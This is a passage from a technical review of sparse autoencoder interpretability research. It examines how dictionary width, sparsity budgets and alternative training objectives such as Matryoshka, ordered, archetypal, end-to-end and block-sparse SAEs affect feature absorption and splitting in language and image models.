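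The measured rates are probably too low. The test requires the main latents to be completely inactive, but absorption can be partial. In one simulation, the parent feature varied slightly in strength, and its latent's activation dropped from 1.00 to 0.22 when the child was present. The test would miss this, as well as cases where several latents share the absorbed information. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Beyond that layer, the model has already copied the first letter to the position where it answers, so deleting latents at the word has little effect.

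The threshold of 0.03 may also affect the comparison between widths. Adding a latent that covers a fifth of the words beginning with L raises F1 enough to count as splitting. A latent that covers only 1% of them doesn't raise it enough, and its words may count as absorbed instead. When latents become narrower in a larger dictionary, some of what would have counted as splitting therefore counts as absorption. The general latent misses the words in both cases, but part of the rise in the absorption rate may come from this change of category.

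### Prefixes, cities and species

With only two widths, the first-letter test cannot show what happens as a dictionary keeps growing. Peng and colleagues tested the SAEs from their persistence experiments, which go up to 131,072 latents. They used three hierarchies, keeping only categories with at least 100 examples:

| Hierarchy | Inputs | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes | 200,000 common English words | 26 first letters, 216 two-letter prefixes |
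| Cities | 69,182 cities | 6 continents, 87 countries |
| Species | 123,495 species, under scientific and common names | 4 kingdoms, 12 phyla, 33 classes, 131 orders, 276 families, 43 genera |

For each category, they chose the latent and activation threshold with the highest F1 on half of the data, then measured F1 on the other half. Without this split, a larger dictionary could score better just because it has more latents that might fit the labels by chance.

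At every level of all three hierarchies, average F1 was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents. This is evidence against larger dictionaries simply replacing general latents with specific ones, which should have lowered the scores for first letters and continents as those for two-letter prefixes and countries rose. Peng and colleagues also counted the pairs of parent and child categories for which the same SAE had two different latents, one identifying each category with an F1 above 0.6. These pairs were also more common in larger SAEs.

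The city test used questions such as "what continent is Paris in" as inputs, because no SAE could reliably detect the continent without such a question. This made the test a favourable case, since the question may lead the embedding model to represent the continent more strongly.

Shi and colleagues warn that SAEs with nearly random directions can score close to fully trained SAEs, so a high score also does not prove that training found the right directions. Peng and colleagues did not include such SAEs in the hierarchy tests, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would come from having more latents to choose from, even if their directions were not well trained.

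They also looked for hierarchies without using labels. In the largest Gemini SAE, they searched for pairs in which a general latent was active on at least 70% of a specific latent's inputs, while the specific latent was active on at most half of the general one's. After they removed pairs with an intermediate latent between them, 114,762 pairs remained. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane. General and specific latents can therefore coexist in large numbers. But the search cannot measure how common absorption is, because a general latent that was no longer active on most of a specific latent's inputs would fail the 70% requirement.

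### The prefix "a"

Individual categories can follow a more complicated pattern than the averages. For words that begin with "a", Peng and colleagues found that the best latent's F1 fell as the Gemini SAE grew, then rose again at larger sizes. They call this mesoscale feature splitting, because the general latent disappears only at intermediate sizes. The table shows the recall of individual latents on four of the 22 two-letter prefixes they tested under "a", with the number of test words in brackets.

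| SAE size | Latent for | "ah" (70) | "ab" (339) | "ap" (292) | "as" (456) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "ap" | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "as" | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| 131,072 | "a" | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | "ah" | 87% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 131,072 | "ab" | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
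| 131,072 | "ap" | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 131,072 | "as" | 3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |

Across the four prefixes combined, the "a" latent has a recall of 96% in the SAE with 512 latents, 37% in the one with 2,048 and 96% in the one with 131,072. In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the "a" latent mainly misses words whose prefix has a more specific latent. That SAE has no good separate latent for "ah", the rarest of the four prefixes, and the "a" latent still covers every "ah" word.

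Even with 2,048 latents, the specific latents have not fully replaced the general one. The "ap" latent is active on 89% of "ap" words and the general latent on 34%, so both are active on at least 23% of them.

### One, two or three latents for a family

Peng and colleagues explain this pattern with a "molecular model", in which a molecule is a learned direction that combines several atoms. In their example of "pet", "cat" and "dog", the result depends on how many latents the SAE has available for the family.

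A single latent that merges all three atoms is active on every pet, so it looks like a latent for "pet". It cannot distinguish cats from dogs, which leaves a squared error of 0.5 on each input if the atoms are perpendicular unit vectors.

If a dictionary has one latent for "pet and cat" and another for "pet and dog", the reconstruction error is zero and only one latent is active per input. But no latent is active on every pet, so the general "pet" latent seems to have vanished, although the directions of both latents contain "pet".

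With three latents, the SAE can again learn one for "pet" if two latents can be active per input. Training must also favour using the third latent, because two are already enough for perfect reconstruction in this example.

A general feature can return when its strength varies relative to that of its child features, because one "pet and cat" latent cannot fit both texts that are mostly about pets in general and texts that are mostly about cats. The theorem on hierarchical features assumes this variation. There would be less reason for a general feature to return if its strength always stayed proportional to that of its children.

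The directions of the "a" latents fit this account. Peng and colleagues approximated directions from smaller SAEs as sums of directions from the SAE with 131,072 latents. In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the "ab" direction was about 0.85 times the larger SAE's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction. The "ap" and "as" directions also included about a third of the larger SAE's "a" direction. Like latent 1085 for "short", these specific latents carried part of the general feature while the general latent was often inactive.

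### Size or sparsity

The number of latents allowed to be active per text also rose with dictionary size, from 32 in the SAEs with 512 and 2,048 latents to 128 in the one with 131,072. The return of the "a" latent could therefore be due to either the larger dictionary or the higher limit on active latents.

To separate the two, Peng and colleagues repeated the test with the SAEs of 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents that they had retrained at the larger budget. Recovery of "a" no longer dipped at intermediate sizes. They suggest that too small a budget may be the main cause of feature splitting. This agrees with the mathematical argument that absorption has no advantage when the budget has room for both parent and child.

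Given the control, the "a" example is weak evidence that a larger dictionary by itself brings back lost general latents, because the latent might never have disappeared with a large enough budget. It is better evidence that small budgets cause general latents to disappear. The control did not include 2,048 latents, the intermediate size in the table, so it could have missed a dip limited to sizes near 2,048. The finding that general and specific latents coexist in the largest SAEs does not depend on the dip.

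Peng and colleagues compared 22 latents for "a" and the two-letter prefixes that start with it, in SAEs with 32,768 and 131,072 latents. The median cosine similarity between pairs fell from 0.144 to 0.008. This is roughly what one would expect if the latents for two-letter prefixes stopped containing the "a" direction, since two latents that each contain 0.35 of it have a cosine similarity of about 0.12 from that component alone. But the budget also doubled between these two SAEs, from 64 to 128, so the larger dictionary may not be the only cause of the fall.

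Peng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Claude 3 Sonnet, in which Templeton and colleagues had found a group of similar latents for San Francisco landmarks near the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. If those latents are molecules that share an atom for the region, the sparsity penalty was too strong. But Claude may instead represent related places with overlapping directions, in which case even an ideal SAE would find similar latents.

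### What stands in for the atoms

Nobody has a list of true atoms for either embedding model, so Peng and colleagues used latents from their largest Gemini SAE, which they describe as proxies. This choice assumes part of what the molecular model is supposed to explain. Each "a" latent at 131,072 is a single atom by construction, because it is one of the directions they use to describe the others. If a still larger SAE split these latents, the supposed atoms would themselves be molecules.

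The approximations can also be interpreted in other ways. Closely approximating the latent that mixes mathematical transforms with the *Transformers* films took 17 directions from the largest SAE, but Peng and colleagues show only the five largest positive terms. A reader who saw only those five could think the latent has a simpler structure than the full sum suggests.

The recall figures don't have this problem because their labels come from spelling, not from another SAE. They show that a general latent lost many of its words in one SAE, while a general latent in a larger SAE covered nearly all of them. The proxies matter only for explaining why this happened.

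### Can changing size and sparsity remove absorption?

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about larger SAEs than Chanin and colleagues, perhaps partly because of the range of sizes tested. The Gemma Scope SAEs in the absorption test had at most about 65,000 latents. If general latents return only in larger dictionaries, a comparison of two smaller sizes could show absorption rising but miss the later recovery. However, the "a" latent's recovery may be due to its larger budget, so size alone may not explain the disagreement.

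In both studies, general latents cover more of their inputs when more latents can be active, but Chanin and colleagues found that precision fell at high L0. Their best F1 scores were at an L0 of at most about 100, while the SAEs with the best average recovery in the hierarchy tests had a budget of 128. These numbers are not directly comparable, because one SAE represents a token in its context and the other a whole text.

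Single words may also be an unusually easy test for the embedding models. Peng and colleagues trained their SAEs mostly on questions and passages, but the prefix test used one word at a time. A word probably has fewer active features than a paragraph, yet a TopK SAE allows the same number of active latents for both. A limit that is barely high enough for a paragraph could easily allow a word's general and specific latents to be active together.

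Even in the largest SAE, the "a" latent missed about 46 of the 1,157 words under the four prefixes. Some of these could be cases like "short", where a latent for an individual word encodes the first letter instead. Peng and colleagues did not test this by deleting latents and measuring how the model's answers changed, so latents for individual words could still cause absorption after the two-letter latents no longer do.

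Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in an artificial dataset with a BatchTopK SAE, but the SAE's fixed budget of 2 was slightly too small for the data. The dataset had 12 features: a parent present on 40% of inputs, a child present on 60% of the parent's inputs, and ten others each present on 15% of inputs. The average number of active features was therefore 0.4 + 0.24 + 1.5 = 2.14, so the experiment does not show that absorption persists when the budget is sufficient.

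The results from the TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B are harder to dismiss because those SAEs were trained on a real residual stream. But nobody knows how many features are active in that stream, so their budgets may have been too small as well. A direct test would be to train SAEs on the same residual stream at sizes well above 65,000, with several budgets at each size, and measure precision as well as absorption. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next test of their theory.

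### A measure that hardly changes with width

Some measurements depend much less on dictionary size. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether SAEs for Gemma 3 27B represent meaning separately from its written form. It used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic script. Karne measured the overlap between two texts as the number of latents active on both divided by the number active on either.

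With 16,384 latents, an English sentence and a reworded Russian version had an average overlap of 0.39 across layers, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The same Serbian sentence written in Latin and Cyrillic had an overlap of 0.73. Karne repeated the comparison with a different dictionary width and found that the effects of script, language, wording and meaning followed the same pattern.

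Latents could split extensively without changing this result. Suppose a small SAE has a "food" latent that is active on both the English and the Russian version of a sentence about cheese. If a larger SAE uses a "cheese" latent on both versions instead, the overlap stays the same. It would fall if "food" split into an English latent and a Russian one. The stable overlap suggests that a wider dictionary does not mainly split latents by language, but it does not show whether general concepts keep their own latents.

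Karne also tested the descriptions that a language model had written for individual latents. Latents missed the content they were described as representing up to four times as often in Serbian as in a reworded English sentence, and up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin script. A latent can therefore have high recall for a concept in English and much lower recall in another language, so comparisons of dictionary sizes that use only English labels may not hold for other languages.

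## Changing the training method to reduce dependence on size

Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs, while Peng and colleagues suspect that a tight budget of active latents matters more than width. Researchers can help separate such causes by training with a new objective while keeping the activations, the number of latents and L0 the same. If an effect of width then disappears, the old objective was at least part of its cause. If the effect remains, it may come from the network or from something both objectives share.

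### Matryoshka SAEs

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) aims to keep general latents in a large dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE has one encoder and one list of latents, but the list contains several dictionaries, each nested inside the next. In the main experiment, on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the list had 65,536 latents, an expansion factor of about 28. The nested dictionaries were the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

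For each batch, the encoder computes the activations of all latents, and BatchTopK keeps the highest ones. The decoder then reconstructs each activation vector five times, once from the active latents of each nested dictionary. The loss is the sum of the five errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{s\in\mathcal{M}}\Bigl\lVert x-b_{\text{dec}}-\sum_{i=1}^{s} f_i(x)\,d_i\Bigr\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

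Here 𝓜 is the set of nested sizes, and the last term is the usual extra loss for dead latents. With only one size in 𝓜, this is an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. A latent near the start of the list affects all five errors, so latents that are useful on many inputs tend to end up early in the list. In a run with 36,864 latents, 22 of the 32 latents active on an average token were among the first 2,304.

Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and a latent for the word "short" is among the last. In an ordinary SAE, the general latent can stay inactive on "short" without reducing accuracy, so one fewer latent needs to be active. In the Matryoshka SAE, the four smaller dictionaries have no latent for "short". If the general latent is inactive, all four reconstructions lose the first-letter information, so absorption raises the loss. This works only if the two latents first appear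 in different dictionaries. If both are among the first 2,048, every dictionary contains both, and the incentive for absorption is unchanged.

Bussmann and colleagues compared their design with six others, using the same training data in the same order. The table shows the results for 65,536 latents at an L0 of 40.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
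| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

They also trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and averaged the results over L0 values of 40, 80 and 160. On almost every measure, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady as the dictionary grew, while the other designs often got worse. One measure was how well the most relevant latent predicted the label in 35 yes-or-no tasks about professions, sentiment, language, code and news. On this measure, Matryoshka SAEs did better than BatchTopK at every L0, but they beat all the other designs only when few latents were active.

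Bussmann and colleagues repeated the meta-SAE test on dictionaries of up to 36,864 latents. A meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions of the largest BatchTopK SAE, and 42% for the Matryoshka SAE. This percentage rose with dictionary size for BatchTopK SAEs but stayed roughly constant for Matryoshka SAEs, so the training objective affects how much structure the latents of a large dictionary share.

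Varying the strength of the nesting gives further evidence that the objective controls absorption. An SAE with three nested dictionaries instead of five preserved the model's predictions better but had more absorption. An SAE with ten had slightly less absorption but preserved predictions considerably less well. Giving more weight to the full dictionary's error also brought both measures closer to those of BatchTopK.

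These experiments show that absorption at a given width can be avoided. They are weaker evidence about what the network represents, because the nested loss rewards general latents whether or not the network uses general features. In a model trained on chess games, where researchers can list many features in advance, Matryoshka SAEs were no better than other designs at finding them. Computing the five reconstructions also made training take about 50% longer.

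### Hedging in the inner dictionaries

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, who described feature hedging, also objected that the inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are small, so they should mix correlated features as any small SAE does.

A short calculation shows how much mixing to expect. Take a parent and a child feature with perpendicular directions aₚ and a_c, both of strength 1, where the child is present on a share q of the parent's inputs. Suppose that the parent's latent is in all L nested dictionaries, and that j of them lack the child's latent. The parent's latent has the direction aₚ + h·a_c and is active at strength 1 whenever the parent is present. Summed over the nested dictionaries, the average error on the parent's inputs is

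$$jq(1-h)^2+L(1-q)h^2$$

The first term is the part of the child that j dictionaries fail to reconstruct. The second is the unwanted trace of the child in all L reconstructions when the child is absent. The sum is lowest at

$$h=\frac{jq}{jq+L(1-q)}$$

If the child is present half the time and there are five dictionaries, h is 0.17 when only the smallest dictionary lacks the child's latent, and 0.44 when only the largest has it. An ordinary SAE with room for both latents would have no mixing, and one with room only for the parent's latent would have h = 0.5. Nesting therefore reduces absorption but gives a large dictionary some of the mixing found in a small one. The absorption test cannot detect this mixing, because a mixed parent latent is still active on all the right words.

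### Ordering every latent

Within one of the groups that nesting creates, the order of the latents makes no difference to the loss. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, go further and treat every latent as the end of its own nested dictionary. Their ordered SAE minimises a weighted average of the errors from the first latent alone, the first two, the first three and so on:

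$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}p(\ell)\,\Bigl\lVert x-\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}f_i(x)\,d_i\Bigr\rVert_2^2$$

where p(ℓ) is the weight for a dictionary that ends at latent ℓ. If this gave each feature a fixed place, researchers could compare two dictionaries latent by latent, without a matching procedure.

Wang and colleagues state a theorem that if the data come from a true dictionary of the same size and the sparse codes are unique, the loss is lowest for the true features, ordered from most to least common. A small example suggests that the theorem needs a further condition. Suppose two features have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and never occur together, one is present on 60% of inputs and the other on 40%, and only one latent may be active at a time. With the true dictionary, the average error is 0.4 using the first latent alone, because it misses the second feature, and zero using both latents.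 Weighting these errors equally gives a loss of 0.2. If the first latent instead represents both features, the error is 0.19 on 40% of inputs, with or without the second latent, so the loss is 0.076. The ordered loss can therefore favour merging similar features even when there are enough latents for both.

On artificial data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, the average cosine between learned and true directions after one-to-one matching was 0.81 for the ordered SAE, compared with 0.50 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.48 for a plain one. The results for Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, were less favourable. Separate training runs of the ordered SAE agreed less on average than those of Matryoshka SAEs, although the first thousand or so latents agreed more. The Gemma results cover only one dictionary size. Checking whether the first 4,096 latents stay the same in a larger ordered dictionary would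 directly test whether ordering reduces dependence on size.

### Tying decoder directions to the data

The decoder directions of an ordinary SAE can point anywhere in activation space. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each one to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, or close to such an average. The dictionary is

$$D=WC+\Lambda$$

where each row of D is a decoder direction. The rows of C are 32,000 cluster centres computed from the activations, and each row of W contains non-negative weights that sum to 1. Λ allows each direction to deviate from its average by a length of at most δ.

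They tested dictionaries of 512 to about 32,000 latents on image classifiers, whose final layer has one weight vector per class. For each class, they found the highest cosine similarity between its weight vector and any decoder direction, then averaged these similarities over classes. The table compares plain TopK SAEs with archetypal SAEs at δ = 1.

| Network | SAE | 512 latents | 4,000 latents | 32,000 latents |
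|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | TopK | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| ConvNeXt | Archetypal | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| ResNet | TopK | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| ResNet | Archetypal | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| ViT | TopK | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| ViT | Archetypal | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

How the constraint changes the effect of width depends on the model. For ConvNeXt, extra latents bring the archetypal SAE much closer to the classifier's directions but don't help the TopK SAE. For ResNet, the archetypal SAE scores almost as well with 512 latents as with 32,000. However, the test may favour archetypal SAEs because a classifier's weight vector for a class often points roughly towards the average activation for that class, and archetypal directions are also averages of activations.

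Archetypal SAEs also learn more similar directions across training runs. In SAEs with 2,000 latents trained on the image model DINOv2, the average cosine between matched directions was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for TopK, and both explained about 89% of the variance. Some of this similarity may come from initialization. In the published pseudocode, W starts as an identity matrix, which places each latent on one cluster centre. If separate runs use the same centres, they start with the same directions.

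### Training on the model's output

An SAE that minimises reconstruction error can spend latents on details of the activations that hardly affect what the network does. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed the objective to avoid this. They replace the activations with the SAE's output, run the rest of the network, and compare its predictions ŷ with the original predictions y. The loss is

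$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{KL}(\hat y,y)+\varphi\lVert f(x)\rVert_1$$

where the KL divergence measures how much the two probability distributions differ. Only the SAE's weights change during training. A second version adds the reconstruction error at later layers, so that the network reaches its predictions in a similar way to before.

Each SAE for GPT-2 small started with 46,080 latents, an expansion factor of 60. The table compares three SAEs that worsened the model's predictions by similar amounts, all trained on the same layer.

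| Training objective | L0 | Live latents | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct activations | 69 | 26,000 | 0.14 |
| Match output | 28 | 22,000 | 0.14 |
| Match output and later layers | 37 | 15,000 | 0.12 |

The ordinary SAE needed almost twice as many active latents and live latents as the SAE trained to match the model's output and later layers. Some of the difference seems to come from splitting. The ordinary SAE had separate latents for "led by", "stop by" and "posted by", while the corresponding latents in the other SAE responded to "by" or "from" across many contexts. In a deeper layer, the ordinary SAE had a group of 593 latents that mostly pointed away from one direction, and the other SAE had only two in that group. Replacing the activations' component along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the model's predictions.

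Output training does not reduce splitting in every group of latents, though. In one group, mostly for the token that separates documents, the SAE trained on output and later layers had 48 latents, compared with two in the ordinary SAE. SAEs trained on output alone also learned quite different latents when started from different random initializations, while the other two kinds were fairly consistent.

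Braun and colleagues then varied the dictionary size for all three objectives. The balance between L0 and prediction loss improved with size but levelled off at an expansion factor of about 60, while the number of live latents continued to rise. Training to match the output therefore reduces the number of latents needed for a given level of performance, but a larger dictionary still uses more. This training also took two to three and a half times as long. The extra computation does not explain the advantage, since ordinary SAEs barely improved with an expansion factor of 100 or with twice as much training data.

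### Blocks for feature manifolds

Dorrell's and Michaud and colleagues' calculations showed why an SAE of single directions may tile a circle more finely as it grows. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace single latents with blocks of b directions. If the code for block g is a vector z_g with b entries and D_g contains its directions, the reconstruction is

$$\hat x=\sum_{g\in S}z_g D_g$$

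where S contains the k blocks with the longest code vectors. All b directions in a chosen block may be active, with positive or negative values. A circle fits in a block of two directions, and moving around it changes the values in the block but requires no new blocks.

On artificial data made by summing lines and curved manifolds, single blocks reconstructed 93% to 97% of the variance of each feature's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. In the image model InceptionV1, each SAE latent responds to curves in a narrow range of orientations, but one block covered all orientations. The many latents for curve orientation therefore result from limiting each latent to a single direction.

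Block-sparse featurizers can also split a manifold between blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, trained them on artificial data with 128 features, half of which were curved. Some manifolds took up two blocks whether the dictionary had 128, 256 or 512 blocks, so splitting occurred even when the number of blocks matched the number of features. Each feature occupied a single block in at least one of ten training runs, which suggests that training can represent a feature with one block but doesn't do so reliably. When a manifold was split, the two blocks usually covered nearly perpendicular directions of it instead of separate stretches.

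Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced this splitting by making blocks with overlapping directions compete. For each input, their method takes blocks in order of strength and skips any that overlaps too much with one already chosen. If two blocks keep growing more alike, the one that has won more often permanently excludes the other. On data with correlated features, the method raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90% without changing the number of blocks, so dictionary size had not caused the splits that the method removed.

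### Choosing a width by description length

Reconstruction error alone gives no stopping point, so the minimum description length principle adds a cost for size. It favours the dictionary that lets someone transmit the activations to a chosen accuracy in the fewest bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues had applied this principle to SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024). For a code with k active blocks out of G, Fel and colleagues write the cost of one activation vector as

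$$L=\log_2\binom{G}{k}+L(z)+L(r)+\frac{L(D)}{N}$$

The terms are the bits needed to name the active blocks, give their values z, correct the remaining error r, and send the dictionary once for all N tokens. For an ordinary SAE, each block is a single latent.

The GPT-2 small SAEs of Leask and colleagues give a worked example. Those with 6,144 and 98,304 latents both have about 44 active per token. Naming 44 latents takes about 373 bits with the smaller dictionary and 549 with the larger, a difference of 176. The number of activation values is the same, so their cost roughly cancels. The larger dictionary leaves a squared error of 1.14 instead of 1.63. If this error is Gaussian and spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, and the required accuracy is finer than either SAE achieves, the larger dictionary saves

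$$\frac{768}{2}\log_2\frac{1.63}{1.14}\approx198\ \text{bits}$$

At 16 bits per weight, sending the extra decoder directions adds about 4 bits per token when spread over 300 million tokens. The larger dictionary still gives a shorter description, but by only about 18 bits per token.

Under the same assumptions, doubling the dictionary is worthwhile only if it lowers the error by more than about 8%, because it adds about 44 bits per token. The doublings from 6,144 to 49,152 latents each lowered the error by 9% or 10%, but the last doubling lowered it by only 6%. The best size by this rule would therefore be 49,152 latents, an expansion factor of 64. If the error were spread over only half as many dimensions, each doubling would have to lower it by about 15%, and no doubling beyond 3,072 latents does. If the required accuracy were so coarse that both SAEs already met it, the smaller one would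 save the full 176 bits, plus the bits for the dictionary.

Blocks save bits because a single label identifies several directions. Identifying 32 active latents out of 32,768 takes about 362 bits, while identifying 8 active blocks of four out of 8,192 takes about 89. On activations from the image model DINOv3, the block codes needed fewer bits than an ordinary SAE at every dictionary width Fel and colleagues tested. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, and the best block size fell slightly as the dictionary grew. The best width can therefore depend on whether each dictionary entry is a single direction or a block.

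Description length measures how compactly a dictionary describes the activations. It doesn't measure whether the network uses the dictionary's directions, and it counts every bit equally, including bits that encode details with no effect on the network's output.

### Choosing a width by the task

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. For example, a researcher may prefer a small dictionary for switching off a broad concept but need a large one to find a rare concept. This recommendation assumes that the researcher knows what the dictionary is for and can measure success.

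How accurately a dictionary must reconstruct activations also depends on the task. Fel and colleagues made DINOv3's activations gradually coarser and measured how well they still supported three tasks. Image classification and segmentation worked almost as well until the coarse versions explained only about 80% of the variance in the originals. Depth estimation needed about 90% to keep 95% of its accuracy. Other things being equal, a dictionary for studying depth may therefore need to be larger than one for studying classification in the same network.

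A Matryoshka SAE lets a researcher postpone part of the choice of dictionary size until after training, because each nested dictionary can then be used on its own. However, the nested dictionaries explained less variance than BatchTopK SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues trained separately at the same sizes and average sparsity.

### Whether a larger plain SAE would do as well

Peng and colleagues reply that larger plain SAEs, with a suitable number of active latents, may reduce the need to build a hierarchy into training. Their largest TopK SAEs had both general and specific latents without any nesting. On this view, the high absorption of the BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents may be partly due to its L0 of 40.

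Researchers could test these positions by training plain TopK and Matryoshka SAEs on the same residual stream, with matched L0 values and dictionaries from a few thousand latents to well beyond 131,072. The plain SAEs would need about 50% more training to use as much compute as the Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption scores alone would favour Matryoshka SAEs even if they replaced absorption with hedging, so the test would also need to compare the direction of each general latent with that of a probe for the same concept. Nesting would be unnecessary if plain SAEs reached the same low absorption at large sizes and higher L0 without losing precision. If their absorption stayed high at every L0 that gave precise latents, the training objective would need to change.

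Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with plain ones at matched width, L0 and training data, but they did not match computation and stopped at 65,536 latents. Peng and colleagues trained plain SAEs but no Matryoshka SAEs to compare them with.
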